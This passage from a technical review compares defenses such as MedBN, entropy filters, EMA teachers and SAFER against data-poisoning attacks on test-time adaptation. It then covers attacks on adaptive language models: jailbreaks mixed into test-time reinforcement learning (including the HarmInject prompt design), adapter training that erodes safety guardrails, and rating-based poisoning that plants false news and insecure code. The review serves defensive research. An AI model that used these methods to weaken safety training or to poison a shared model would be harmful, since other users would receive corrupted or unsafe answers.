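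MedBN also works with other adaptation methods and networks. With TENT, it reduced the success rate of targeted attacks on CIFAR-10-C from 72.4% to 18.4%. In semantic segmentation, the rate fell from 69.2% to zero. Small batches weaken the defense. With about 20% of each batch malicious, reducing the batch size from 200 images to 16 raised the targeted success rate against MedBN from 2.8% to 12.7% on CIFAR-100-C.

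On CIFAR-10-C, combining the median with mixed statistics further reduced the targeted attack's success rate to 8.8% and the error under the indiscriminate attack to 19.1%.

#### When the attacker hits every batch

Those results come from attacks on one batch at a time, after the model has adapted to benign batches. *MedBN* also reports results for a cumulative attack, with malicious samples in every batch. In that setting, the targeted attack on TENT succeeded 74.2% of the time on CIFAR-10-C with ordinary normalization and 18.8% of the time with MedBN. On ImageNet-C, the rates were 83.6% and 0.4%.

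For the indiscriminate attack on CIFAR-10-C, the paper's printed averages don't match its results for the 15 corruption types. Averaging those results gives TENT an error of 31.4% with ordinary normalization and 20.8% with MedBN, compared with 28.1% and 20.3% under single-batch attacks. The damage therefore builds up somewhat with ordinary normalization and hardly at all with MedBN.

The CIFAR-100-C results are harder to use because TeBN's error was 59.8% under one version of the attack and 52.0% under the other. TeBN carries nothing over from one batch to the next, so both versions should raise its error by the same amount.

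In this cumulative attack, the malicious samples still share a batch with their victims, so the attack doesn't test MedBN against attacks like those of Su and colleagues, in which whole malicious batches corrupt the weights before the victims arrive. Using a median in the normalization layers doesn't stop entropy minimization from reinforcing a wrong prediction.

#### What the median costs without an attack

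*MedBN* describes the loss of accuracy as negligible. That is fair for the CIFAR benchmarks, where the error rises by at most about 2 points, but not for ImageNet-C:

| Method on ImageNet-C | Error, ordinary | Error, MedBN | Error under indiscriminate attack, ordinary | Error under indiscriminate attack, MedBN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TeBN | 66.6% | 69.6% | 81.5% | 69.7% |
| TENT | 61.1% | 68.4% | 72.8% | 68.0% |
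| ETA | 59.1% | 66.2% | 74.2% | 68.5% |
| SoTTA | 60.9% | 64.4% | 66.1% | 64.2% |

TENT with MedBN does worse than TeBN with ordinary normalization, so the median cancels everything TENT gained from updating its weights. MedBN raises TENT's error by 7.3 points in an ordinary batch and lowers it by 4.8 in an attacked one. It therefore reduces TENT's average error only when more than 60% of batches are under this attack. For TeBN, the threshold is 20%. An operator who mainly fears targeted attacks might still accept the higher error, provided that MedBN really does protect against them.

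### Why a median is hard to attack with gradients

The ImageNet-C results may overstate how robust MedBN is. Without a defense, ImageNet-C is the easiest of the three benchmarks to attack and CIFAR-10-C the hardest. With MedBN, ImageNet-C is the hardest and CIFAR-10-C the easiest. The median may help more on ImageNet-C, but the same reversal would appear if the attack had failed to find malicious images that would have worked there.

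The attacker searches for malicious values by following gradients, but the gradient through a median can be zero even when a larger change would move the median. Suppose the benign values are 1, 2, 4 and 5, and the malicious value is $x$. When $x$ is 0, the median is 2, and raising $x$ slightly doesn't change it. The gradient is therefore zero and the search doesn't raise $x$, even though raising it to 4 would raise the median to 4.

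The formula for a single layer shows what is left. With ordinary normalization, the effect of a malicious activation on the target's output is proportional to $1 + z_{\text{tgt}}z_i$, where the 1 comes from the mean. With MedBN, for any malicious activation that isn't itself the median, it becomes

$$\frac{\partial f(x_{\text{tgt}})}{\partial x_i} = -\frac{w}{n\rho}\,z_{\text{tgt}}\,z_i .$$

When the median serves as the center, the attacker can still see how to change the spread but gets almost no information about how to move the center. Enough malicious values crossing the median together would still move it.

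Researchers call this gradient masking, which means that the defense makes attacks harder to find without removing them. An attacker can often get around it by finding malicious images on a similar model without the defense, then submitting them to the defended one.

#### MedBN's own adaptive attack

The attacker in *MedBN* computes gradients through the median. There is also an attack designed specifically for the defense, which adds the penalty

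$$\big|\mathrm{med}(B_{\text{mal}}) - \mathrm{med}(B_{\text{ben}})\big|$$

to keep the median of the malicious samples close to that of the benign ones. The success rates below are for targeted attacks on TENT.

| Attack | Ordinary normalization | MedBN |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knows the current weights | 72.4% | 18.4% |
| Knows only the initial weights | 53.7% | 11.2% |
| Adds the median penalty | 31.9% | 7.5% |

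The specially designed attack is weaker than the plain one because its penalty discourages the attacker from moving MedBN's center. If the malicious and benign values have the same median, the whole batch has that median too. Matching medians might help against a detector that looks for outliers, but MedBN doesn't detect or reject anything. The result is therefore very weak evidence of how MedBN would perform against an attack that tried to exploit its weaknesses.

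The search also ran for only 100 rounds, compared with 500 in the original attack. That was enough against ordinary normalization, but a search with poorer gradients may need more.

### Attacks crafted without the median

Rifat and colleagues crafted malicious images on a model with ordinary batch normalization and submitted them to systems that used MedBN. Forty of the 200 images were malicious, well short of the majority at which the theorem stops applying. The researchers describe MedBN as "largely ineffective" at preventing the damage, but they show the result only in a bar chart for CIFAR-10-C, without exact figures, so it is hard to say how much protection remained.

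They conclude that MedBN only makes malicious images harder to generate. That may be right, but they also used a different attack objective from the one in *MedBN*, which could explain their result instead. Separating the two explanations would require crafting images with the same objective twice, once through the median and once through the mean, and submitting both sets to the same MedBN system. None of these papers reports that comparison.

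Nguyen and Nguyen give exact figures for their trigger attack, which they also crafted with ordinary normalization. On CIFAR-10-C it succeeded as follows:

| Method | Sine wave, ordinary | Sine wave, MedBN | Corner patches, ordinary | Corner patches, MedBN |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TENT | 89.6% | 78.0% | 79.3% | 71.9% |
| RPL | 93.2% | 76.9% | 86.8% | 81.3% |
| EATA | 90.2% | 79.2% | 80.3% | 73.8% |
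| SAR | 95.9% | 84.4% | 93.3% | 83.1% |
| DeYO | 91.2% | 79.1% | 82.5% | 73.9% |

They attribute MedBN's resistance in earlier tests to gradient masking and argue that shifts in the mean carry over to the median. But their attacker supplies half of every batch, and MedBN's theorem covers only smaller shares. At exactly half, the malicious values can push the median to the edge of the benign range. They didn't test smaller malicious shares, so their results show MedBN failing only outside the conditions its theorem covers.

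#### What a fair test would require

An attack on MedBN needs a usable gradient. The attacker could classify the batch with the real median but compute gradients as if the layer had used a mean. This would show the true effect of each change and still give a direction in which to move the center. The images from Rifat and colleagues would be a good starting point for this search.

The attack should also target the spread, which MedBN does not protect. An indiscriminate attacker could try to inflate it in the channels that matter most and wouldn't need to move the median.

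Evaluators should vary the malicious share of the batch from about 5% to 40%, since the theorem no longer applies once the attacker controls half the batch. They should start the attack search from several points and run it until more rounds stop improving the attack. For each batch, they should count the strongest attack tried, including the plain one. An adaptive attack that does worse than the plain attack needs fixing before anyone draws conclusions about the defense.

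The same standard applies to combinations of defenses. An adversarially trained model might tolerate the shifts that a median fails to remove, and such models are readily available for ImageNet. Wu and colleagues combined hardened models with mixed statistics, but none of these papers combines them with a median.

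## Defenses that filter samples or slow the updates

A median limits how far malicious samples can shift a batch's statistics, but the model can still learn from those samples. Many TTA methods restrict that learning by leaving unreliable samples out of the weight update or by letting each batch change the model only slightly.

### When the filter acts

EATA and SAR leave out samples whose predictions have high entropy. With either method, a batch goes through these steps:

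1. The network classifies the whole batch, normalizing with the batch's own mean and variance.
2. The system computes the entropy of each prediction.
3. It discards every sample whose entropy is above a threshold. (EATA also discards repetitive samples.)
4. It updates the weights using the samples that remain.

The system can't compute a sample's entropy until the network has classified it. By then, the sample has already affected how the network normalizes the other images in the batch, so discarding it only keeps it out of the weight update. An operator could classify the batch again without the discarded samples, but this would roughly double the computation for each prediction.

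SoTTA filters by confidence instead, leaving out samples whose most likely class has a low probability. Rejected samples still affect its running average of the statistics unless the system computes it from its memory of confident samples.

The success rates of targeted attacks in *MedBN* suggest that the running average matters much more than the filter. The sEMA method in the table has no filter and only keeps a running average, which starts from the training statistics and gives each new batch a weight of 20%.

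| Method | Filter | Running average | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C | ImageNet-C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TENT | None | No | 72.4% | 79.3% | 91.5% |
| ETA | Entropy | No | 75.1% | 80.0% | 94.5% |
| SAR | Entropy | No | 77.4% | 81.6% | 64.5% |
| SoTTA | Confidence | Yes | 21.5% | 7.6% | 15.3% |
| sEMA | None | Yes | 18.2% | 8.7% | 11.0% |

ETA's entropy filter doesn't protect against the attack on any benchmark, and SAR does better than TENT only on ImageNet-C. SoTTA resists the attack, but sEMA does about as well without a filter. If the current batch has a weight of 20%, 40 malicious samples influence the statistics about as much as 8 would in TeBN, at least for small changes.

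The running average adjusts more slowly when conditions change. It may also fail against an attacker who shifts the statistics in the same direction in every batch, which a trigger could make possible. After five such batches, the manipulated statistics would make up 67% of the average. The repeated attacks in *MedBN* succeeded against sEMA only 16.1% of the time on CIFAR-10-C, but they had a new target in each batch, so their effects would not be expected to accumulate.

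Rifat and colleagues, by contrast, found SoTTA about as vulnerable as TENT. They may have tested a version that normalized using only the current batch, which would explain the difference, but they don't say whether they did.

### Why crafted samples pass the filter

These filters don't protect even the weight update well. *MedBN* reports that when 40 of the 200 images in a CIFAR-10-C batch (20%) were malicious, malicious images still made up at least 15% of those that passed ETA's and SoTTA's filters. A malicious image was therefore at least 70% as likely to pass as a benign one.

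The filters assume that harmful samples produce uncertain predictions, but malicious samples often produce confident ones. In *MedBN*, malicious samples cluster at low entropy under both targeted and indiscriminate attacks. Rifat and colleagues found that their malicious samples had mostly low entropies, distributed much like those of benign samples.

Nguyen and Nguyen attribute the low entropy of their malicious samples to an optimization that minimizes uncertainty. But their attack loss applies to the triggered images, not to the malicious ones. The entropy may also be low because malicious images need unusually strong activations to shift the statistics, and strong activations tend to produce confident predictions. Either way, an attacker who knew about the filter could add a term to the loss that keeps the entropy low.

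A stricter threshold would remove more malicious samples, but also the badly corrupted benign images that the model most needs to adapt to.

### Sharpness-aware updates

SAR and SoTTA also change how the model learns from the samples that pass. Ordinary entropy minimization follows the gradient $g$ at the current weights. A sharpness-aware update instead uses the gradient at a nearby point where the entropy is higher:

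$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla \bar H\!\left(\theta + r\,\frac{g}{\lVert g\rVert}\right),$$

where $r$ is the distance to that point. This favors weights at which small changes barely affect the entropy, so that an occasional large, noisy gradient does less harm. The extra gradient roughly doubles the cost of each update.

Malicious samples don't typically have large gradients, however. *MedBN* found them concentrated where gradients are small. In 2025, Rifat and colleagues reported that the gradients of their malicious samples were about the same size as those of benign samples, and many were small. Both papers conclude that sharpness-aware updates offer little protection.

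Under the Feature Collapse Attack, error rates on CIFAR-10-C were 38.0% for TENT, 37.3% for SAR and 38.4% for SoTTA. TeBN, which makes no weight updates, had an error rate of 38.9%. This seems to confirm that the attack did its damage through the batch statistics, so a better update rule could hardly have helped. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether sharpness-aware updates protect later batches.

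The experiments by Su and colleagues are more relevant to that question, because their malicious samples can harm benign ones only by changing the model's weights. SAR withstood the attacks better than EATA on CIFAR-10-C, but on CIFAR-100-C the high-entropy attack raised SAR's error from 31.6% to 56.1% and EATA's from 32.2% to only 37.9%. The low-entropy attack raised EATA's error to 47.3%. An unadapted model misclassifies 46.2% of those images, so each method did worse than no adaptation under the attack that harmed it more.

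### Limiting what one batch can change

An EMA teacher doesn't need to recognize malicious samples. Its weights $\theta'$ follow those of the updated model, $\theta$, at a distance:

$$\theta'_{t+1} = \alpha\,\theta'_t + (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{t+1}.$$

Su and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.999. If an attack moves the updated model to a new position and it stays there, the teacher covers 0.1% of the distance after one batch, about 10% after 100 and 63% after 1,000. This delay gives benign updates time to undo the damage, but lasting damage eventually reaches the teacher.

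At one severity, the 15 corruption types of CIFAR-10-C total 150,000 images, or 750 batches of 200. Even if an attack succeeded in the first batch, the teacher would have covered only about half the distance by the end, so a longer test of the defense could give a worse result. The teacher also requires a second copy of the model, and it learns useful changes as slowly as harmful ones.

Random restoration, which CoTTA also uses, resets each weight to its source value with a small probability $p$ after every batch. If malicious updates push a weight by $g$ each time, its expected distance $d$ from the source value follows

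$$d_{t+1} = (1-p)(d_t + g),$$

which levels off at $g(1-p)/p$. With $p = 0.01$, as in the tests by Su and colleagues, the weight moves at most 99 times as far as a single update would push it. Once the attack stops, half of the displacement disappears within 69 batches, but useful adaptation fades at the same rate.

### Which measures help most

Su and colleagues added these measures to plain entropy minimization and attacked each version on CIFAR-10-C. They set a strict entropy threshold of 5% of the maximum, so with ten classes, a sample passes only if the model gives its top class a probability of at least about 98%. For augmentation, they trained the model to give an image and its altered copies the same prediction.

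| Measures added | Benign error, low-entropy attack | Benign error, high-entropy attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 54.1% | 73.9% |
| Random restoration | 29.7% | 50.7% |
| Entropy threshold | 46.2% | 35.9% |
| Threshold and augmentation | 24.0% | 20.1% |
| Threshold, augmentation and EMA teacher | 20.2% | 19.8% |
| All four | 20.4% | 20.3% |

(The published table leaves entropy minimization unticked in the row for restoration alone. This is probably a mistake, because without weight updates there would be nothing to restore.)

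The threshold halves the error under the high-entropy attack, whose samples it was meant to exclude. Under the low-entropy attack, the error remains above the unadapted model's 43.8%. Augmentation then gives the largest further reduction, and adding the EMA teacher brings the error close to TENT's 19.7% without an attack. Restoration reduces the error when used alone, but not when added to the other three measures.

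Su and colleagues call both augmentation and the EMA teacher very effective. The table supports this for augmentation, at least in combination with a threshold. The teacher was tested only after the other two measures had removed most of the damage, so it had little left to improve. Su and colleagues also don't report each version's error without an attack, so we don't know how much the defenses themselves reduce accuracy.

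The attacker didn't prepare for these defenses either. The surrogate learned from the service's predictions, but the search for malicious pixels didn't include random augmentation. A stronger test would average the attacker's gradient over many randomly augmented copies of each image.

### Periodic resets

An operator can also restore all the source weights at regular intervals. Rifat and colleagues write that frequent resets would make cumulative threats like TePA "non-existent", but they don't test this. Measurements by Cong and colleagues allow a rough estimate for TENT, because they give its accuracy on CIFAR-10 images with glass blur after a run of all-malicious or all-benign batches.

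| Batches since the source weights | All malicious | All benign |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 63.9% | 63.9% |
| 10 | 63.2% | 65.6% |
| 20 | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| 40 | 57.4% | 68.9% |

A reset every 20 batches would limit the loss to 2.7 points instead of 6.5. On a benign stream, the first 20 batches bring 4.4 of the 5.0 points gained over 40 batches, although the model would have to regain them after every reset. Resetting therefore looks worthwhile against TePA, but TePA is a fairly weak attack on TENT, and the attacks by Su and colleagues would probably do more damage between resets.

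The right reset interval also depends on the method. Against test-time training (TTT), 50 malicious images were enough to lower accuracy from 62.9% to 30.9%, so resets would have to be much more frequent. Resets would not stop an attack that works within a single batch, however frequent they are.

### Cleaning the images first

Instead of protecting the model, an operator could try to remove the malicious perturbations. Cong and colleagues tested this by sending 100 malicious images to a ResNet-18 adapted with TTT and measuring its accuracy on foggy pictures. They applied three kinds of cleaning:

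- reducing each color channel to 4 or 2 bits
- resizing the image at random and padding its edges
- compressing it as a JPEG at several quality levels

The three defenses cleaned benign images as well as malicious ones, because a real system couldn't tell them apart. None of them stopped accuracy from falling, and stronger JPEG compression made it fall further. It is unsurprising that random resizing failed, because TePA already resizes images at random while searching for the perturbation. The attacker did not specifically prepare for the other two defenses.

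Adversarial training stopped the attack, although Cong and colleagues say in their introduction that none of the defenses they tried was effective. They object that each training epoch took about 13 times as long and that the resulting model was less accurate on benign images.

### Why the results seem to conflict

Augmentation protected the model in experiments by Su and colleagues, but Hoang and colleagues found that it made their attack, which uses unmodified images, more damaging. A computed perturbation depends on exact pixel values, so blurring or recoloring the image weakens it and can restore the correct label. An unmodified image has no perturbation to weaken, so the model tends to misclassify the altered copies in the same way, and training on them reinforces the error.

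CoTTA has a reputation for robustness while EATA and SAR have shown poor results, largely because the studies measured different things. All the results below are for altered images on CIFAR-10-C.

| Study and measure | Malicious samples in the victims' batch? | EATA | SAR | CoTTA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *MedBN*, targeted ASR | Yes | 75.1% (ETA) | 77.4% | Not tested |
| Rifat and colleagues, benign error | Yes | 23.1% → 40.2% | 19.7% → 37.3% | Not tested |
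| Su and colleagues, benign error, worse of their two attacks | No | 18.0% → 45.2% | 18.9% → 26.8% | 16.5% → 18.1% |
| Nguyen and Nguyen, ASR with the sine wave | Yes | 90.2% | 95.9% | 13.6% |

Two of the three studies of within-batch attacks did not include CoTTA. CoTTA did well in the tests by Su and colleagues, which shows that its weights are hard to corrupt. It may still be vulnerable to the Distribution Invading Attack and the Feature Collapse Attack, because both act through statistics that CoTTA also takes from the batch.

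The trigger attack provides the only direct comparison within a batch, and CoTTA resisted it much better than the filters did. Against CoTTA, the attack succeeded 13.6% of the time with the sine wave and 13.0% with the corner patches, compared with about 3% without an attack. But when Nguyen and Nguyen also blurred, cropped and flipped the malicious images, the rates rose to 41.4% and 41.6%.

They attribute CoTTA's initial resistance to its EMA teacher, and argue that augmentation produces consistent gradients that accumulate in the average. CoTTA's own augmentation is a simpler explanation. CoTTA can average its predictions over altered copies of each image, which would weaken a fragile perturbation but not one that survives blurring and cropping. Testing the teacher and the augmentation separately would show which is responsible. The attacker also did not try to simulate CoTTA's updates,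 so an attack could probably achieve more than 41%.

### SAFER and pooled predictions

Koziak and Guo (2026), in *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation*, propose a defense called SAFER that can be added to an existing TTA method. It makes four altered copies of each image, always including some blurring or removal of fine detail, and runs all five versions through the network. It then scores each version $v$ by how well its features agree with those of the others:

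$$r_v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{u\neq v}\ \frac{1}{dB}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\tilde z^{(v)}_{b,k}\,\tilde z^{(u)}_{b,k}.$$

Here $\tilde z^{(v)}_{b,k}$ is the standardized value of feature $k$ in version $v$ of image $b$, $N$ is the number of altered copies, $d$ is the number of features and $B$ is the batch size. SAFER sets negative scores to zero, drops the version with the lowest score, and averages the remaining versions' predictions, weighted by their scores. The user receives this average, and the TTA method adapts to it.

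The tests use images that an attacker perturbed using a separate surrogate model, with a perturbation limit of 8/255. The table shows TENT's accuracy on PACS, a collection of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches, for different shares of attacked images.

| Defense | 0% attacked | 50% attacked | 100% attacked |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 85.4% | 53.1% | 27.8% |
| JPEG compression | 84.6% | 80.1% | 75.8% |
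| Plain average over the five versions | 84.3% | 80.4% | 76.8% |
| SAFER | 84.6% | 80.8% | 79.8% |

These accuracies cover the whole stream, including the attacked images, so they don't measure harm to benign samples. When every image is attacked, the stream has no benign samples. The attacker perturbs each image only to get that image misclassified, so this is mostly an evasion attack. When Su and colleagues submitted such images to TENT, its error on benign CIFAR-10-C samples fell from 19.7% to 18.6%.

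The results on mixed batches give a rough estimate of how much attacked images reduce accuracy on benign ones. If they had no such effect, TENT's accuracy with 50% attacked images should be 56.6%, midway between the other two values, but it was 3.5 points lower. If the whole shortfall came from benign images, their accuracy fell by about 7 points. The same calculation gives about 3 points for SAFER. However, accuracy on the attacked images may have been lower in mixed batches, and only separate figures for benign images could rule that out.

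This difference in measurement also explains why JPEG compression worked for Koziak and Guo but failed against TePA. Koziak and Guo mainly measured whether compression restores the correct label of an attacked image, while Cong and colleagues measured whether it stops attacked images from damaging the model for others.

SAFER might give attackers another way to affect other users. The score $r_v$ sums over every image in the batch, so all users get the same weights, and malicious images help determine which version the system drops for everyone. Koziak and Guo don't test an attack on these weights.

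The SAFER paper also tests an attacker who knows about the random alterations and averages the gradient over one or more samples of them. On the paintings in PACS, with every image attacked, accuracy falls from over 70% under the ordinary attack to between 13 and 18% with one sample per step, and to 6 or 7% with eight. The paper acknowledges that SAFER protects only against attacks prepared on a surrogate model without knowledge of the defense.

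SAFER needs about five times as much computation as the method it protects. Using only two altered copies reduces this to three times and keeps most of the benefit. At a 50% attack rate, its advantage over JPEG compression is less than one point. Koziak and Guo report that without an attack, SAFER lowers accuracy by one to two points on PACS and VLCS, another collection of photographs. The loss is sometimes larger, as on one part of VLCS, where TENT's accuracy fell from 72.6% to 67.0%.

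### Separating users

A more direct remedy is to batch each user's images separately and keep a separate copy of the adapted weights for each account. Each user's predictions would then depend only on the source model and that user's own images, so an attacker with another account could not affect them, however many images the attacker sent. This defense needs no assumption about what malicious samples look like.

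Storing separate adapted parameters for each user would take little space with TENT, which adapts very few parameters. The bigger problem is that the model would have less data to adapt to for each user. If someone submits a single image, the statistics come from that image alone, unless the system falls back on the training statistics. In Cong and colleagues' glass-blur measurements, TENT improved about a third as much with 10 benign batches (2,000 images) as with 40. Many users would never submit that many images. The service would also lose some of the efficiency of large batches, unless it processed users' images together but computed each user's statistics separately.

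Separating inputs by account doesn't help if malicious images reach the model through the victim's own account, for example if the victim's application classifies pictures that strangers have posted. The operator would then have to separate inputs by origin, but may not know where each one came from.

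## Attacks on adaptive language models and federated systems

Large language models normalize the activations for each token (a word or part of a word) separately, so they have none of the shared batch statistics that Nguyen and Nguyen, among others, exploit. But a model that updates its weights on the questions it receives can still learn something harmful from one user's questions. This can harm other users if they receive the updated weights, and the published experiments differ greatly in who receives them.

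### Learning from a majority vote

*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced test-time reinforcement learning, which trains a language model on questions without known answers. The model samples several answers to each question, and the system treats the most common one as correct. Answers that match it receive a reward of 1, and the rest receive 0.

Suppose the right answer to a math question is 12, and the model's five samples are 15, 12, 15, 9 and 15. The usual training method, group relative policy optimization, subtracts the average reward (0.6) from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation (0.49).

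| Sampled answer | Times sampled | Reward | Reward relative to the group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 | 3 | 1 | +0.82 |
| 12 | 1 | 0 | −1.22 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | −1.22 |

The update makes 15 more likely and 12 less likely, although 12 is the correct answer. If all five samples had agreed, every relative reward would have been zero and the model would have learned nothing. Like entropy minimization, the method reinforces whatever the model already ranks highest.

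Sampling more answers doesn't solve the problem. If the model gives the wrong answer, 15, 60% of the time and 12 otherwise, a vote among five samples picks 15 about 68% of the time, and a vote among 64 picks it about 93% of the time. In *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) distinguish errors due to a small sample from errors that the model makes consistently. They note that a system generally can't identify the consistent errors without outside information, so their method addresses only the effects of small samples.

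### Harmful prompts in the vote

Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, mixed jailbreaks into questions from the AMC, a mathematics competition. A jailbreak is a prompt meant to make a model comply with a request it should refuse. The researchers tested five small Qwen and Llama models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

There were about 50 jailbreak prompts, 60% of the number of math questions. They came from one of three collections: JailbreakV-28k, WildJailbreak, or a set that other researchers had tuned against Llama 8B (the "Llama artifacts"). The system took a vote among 64 answers to each prompt. For language models, the attack success rate (ASR) is the share of harmful requests that produce a harmful response. The table gives the ASR before and after training, measured on held-out jailbreaks from the same collection.

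| Model | JailbreakV-28k | WildJailbreak | Llama artifacts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 0.5B | 27% → 5% | 41% → 3% | 74% → 0% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 22% → 10% | 36% → 2% | 82% → 94% |
| Llama 1B | 9% → 2% | 6% → 1% | 18% → 0% |
| Llama 3B | 5% → 1% | 35% → 16% | 8% → 0% |
| Llama 8B | 1% → 1% | 3% → 0% | 90% → 88% |

Khattar and colleagues conclude that training amplifies the model's existing behavior, so a model that mostly refuses will refuse more often and one that mostly complies will comply more often. The results fit the claim about refusal fairly well, but the claim about compliance rests on a single case in this table, Qwen 1.5B with the Llama artifacts. Qwen 0.5B initially complied with 74% of the same kind of prompt but complied with none after training.

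The way the system counts votes could explain this exception. The system treats the last token of each response as the answer. Refusals tend to end in the same few ways, while harmful responses end in many different ways. If three of five responses comply but each ends differently, and the other two refuse with the same ending, refusal wins the vote. Training then strengthens refusal even though the model complied more often. Khattar and colleagues use the same difference in endings to explain why refusals grew more than harmful responses did.

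Something other than the jailbreaks may have caused some of the smaller changes. Training Llama 3B on math questions alone lowered its ASR on WildJailbreak from 35% to 5%, a larger drop than when the training data also included jailbreaks. The starting rates also vary between experiments. Untrained Llama 1B had an ASR of 0% on the Llama artifacts in one experiment and 18% in another.

#### The effect on mathematics

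Every model learned less mathematics when its training data included jailbreaks. These are the accuracies on the AMC questions:

| Model | Before training | Math only | With JailbreakV-28k | With WildJailbreak | With Llama artifacts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen 0.5B | 8.0% | 14.8% | 10.7% | 13.0% | 13.3% |
| Qwen 1.5B | 24.0% | 37.7% | 35.0% | 32.3% | 36.0% |
| Llama 1B | 6.2% | 10.8% | 6.1% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
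| Llama 3B | 22.0% | 31.5% | 18.1% | 20.5% | 21.7% |
| Llama 8B | 6.5% | 14.0% | 9.0% | 6.2% | 0.0% |

The Qwen models kept part of their gain, but the Llama models mostly ended up below their starting accuracy. In the training logs, they resorted to stock phrases. Llama 1B often wrote "This is a classic problem, and the answer is 0", whatever the question.

Harmless prompts also caused damage. When Khattar and colleagues replaced the jailbreaks with 50 ordinary chatbot requests, all five models became less safe. Llama 3B's ASR on JailbreakV-28k rose from 4% to 20%, and its math accuracy was 14.6 points lower than with math-only training. Rewarding the model for following instructions apparently also made it more likely to follow harmful ones. An attacker trying to make a model less safe might therefore do better with harmless requests than with jailbreaks.

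#### Hiding a jailbreak behind a math question

Khattar and colleagues also designed a prompt called HarmInject, which combines a jailbreak with a math question and tells the model that it will get no reward unless it answers both. In the strongest result, the attack success rate against Llama 8B on JailbreakV-28k rose from about 1% to 45%, and the model's math accuracy fell to 3.3%.

The threat about rewards is false. The vote depends only on the final answer, so a response that refused the harmful part and gave the most popular answer to the math question would earn the same reward. The attack probably works because responses that answer the math question also tend to comply with the jailbreak, so training reinforces both. A simple filter that withholds rewards when the winning answer isn't a number stopped the effect of plain jailbreaks on Qwen 0.5B, but HarmInject responses pass it because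 they end in a number.

However, the attacker needs a lot of control over the training data, which consisted entirely of HarmInject prompts in these tests. The choice of jailbreak also mattered. With prompts built from JailbreakV-28k, Llama 8B's attack success rate rose for about 100 steps and then returned to its starting level.

None of these experiments measures harm to other users. Khattar and colleagues report benchmark scores after training on a fixed collection of prompts. The math questions can stand in for other people's queries, and the lower accuracy suggests that those people would get worse answers if a service trained a shared model this way. But in the mixed runs, the model trained on each prompt about 20 times, so a model that trained on each query once would probably change much less.

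### Updates that only the attacker receives

Other language-model systems adapt separately for each request. *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails* (Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski, 2026) tested three versions of this on 50 harmful requests. In the first, the model trained on the request itself; in the second, on five other harmful requests, each paired with the opening words of a compliant reply; and in the third, on such an opening for the original request. An attack counted as successful if at least one of ten replies was harmful.

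Without adaptation, the average success rate was 4%. Training on the request alone raised it to 17%, while the other two versions raised it to 95% and 93%. These figures are for training a small set of added weights, called an adapter, instead of the whole model. The system discards the changes after each request, so they affect only the replies the attacker receives.

In *Adaptation or Poisoning?* (Feng, Qu and colleagues, 2026), the adapter persists for a whole conversation. The attacker sends 12 messages that escalate from a harmless question to a harmful request. The model learns from the first 11 and then answers the 12th. To separate the effect of learning from ordinary persuasion, Feng and colleagues sent the same messages to a copy of the model that didn't update.

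Across four models and 100 conversations, learning raised the success rate by 13 percentage points when the attacker got one reply to the final request, and by 22 points when the attacker got ten. For Llama 3.1 8B, learning raised the ten-reply rate from 20% to 51%. Most of the increase disappeared when the model still answered the attacker's messages but trained on unrelated text or on harmless text about the same topic. The increase therefore depended mostly on the content of the training text rather than on updating alone.

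The service deletes the adapter when the conversation ends. Even if it reused the adapter for other people, this attack would have little effect on them. When the earlier messages were removed, the adapters on Qwen3-8B raised the success rate from 1% to 8% for the request each attack targeted, but only to 2.1% for the other 99 requests.

A safety filter flagged all 100 attacks before the final message. Antonelli and colleagues proposed a detector that checks whether a set of harmful replies has become more likely, but it missed all 73 successful attacks on Qwen3-8B. Both studies show that adaptation can weaken a model's safety training, but neither shows one customer's messages changing the replies another customer receives.

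### Ratings that change the model for everyone

A provider that retrains its model on users' ratings lets one user influence the answers that others receive. This isn't strictly test-time adaptation, because the provider collects ratings first and retrains later. The training signal also comes from the user rather than from the model's own predictions, so an attacker can reward an answer that the model would rarely give.

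The attacker can't write the model's reply, so in *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) ask the model to flip a coin and state either a truth or a falsehood. They give the falsehood a positive rating. A roughly even split works best, because the attacker can't upvote a reply that never appears, and upvoting a reply the model always gives changes little. Qwen 2.5 7B gave the false reply 47% of the time.

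In most of the tests, Hillel and colleagues retrained Zephyr 7B, another language model, on 2,000 ratings, 200 of which came from the attacker. They then asked about the target topics without mentioning a coin flip, as another user would. The first column of results is for questions with two answer options.

| Content that the attacker promotes | Chose the attacker's option | Produced it in an open-ended answer |
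| --- | --- | --- |
| A fictional animal | 65% (5% before) | No clear effect |
| False financial news | 81% (34% before) | No clear effect |
| Insecure program code | 53% | 60% |

The two-option results overstate the attack's strength, since guessing would already give 50%. Hillel and colleagues found that the attack hardly changed open-ended answers about the fictional animal and the false news, even with up to 5,000 ratings and up to 40% of them malicious. In a preliminary test with 10,000 ratings, half of them malicious, the false content appeared in 16% of answers. Insecure code was easier to promote, perhaps because the model could already write it.

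Ordinary ratings did little to weaken the attack in the two-option tests. With 100 malicious ratings among about 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose the false news 73% of the time. The result depends on the training method. Most tests used KTO, which learns from individual positive and negative ratings. With DPO, which learns from pairs of preferred and rejected replies, the reported effect for the fictional animal was only 11% on two-option questions and 5% in open-ended answers. Hillel and colleagues call the two methods comparable, but these figures don't support that.

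The experiments simulate the provider's retraining instead of attacking a live service. Still, the insecure-code result is good evidence that one user's ratings could affect the answers other users get.

### Models that combine images and text

Vision-language models such as CLIP classify an image by comparing it with written descriptions of the possible classes. *Advancing Reliable Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models under Visual Variations* (2025) divides adaptation methods for these models into two main groups. Prompt-based methods adjust the numerical representation of the text, while cache-based methods store features of earlier images and compare new images with them.

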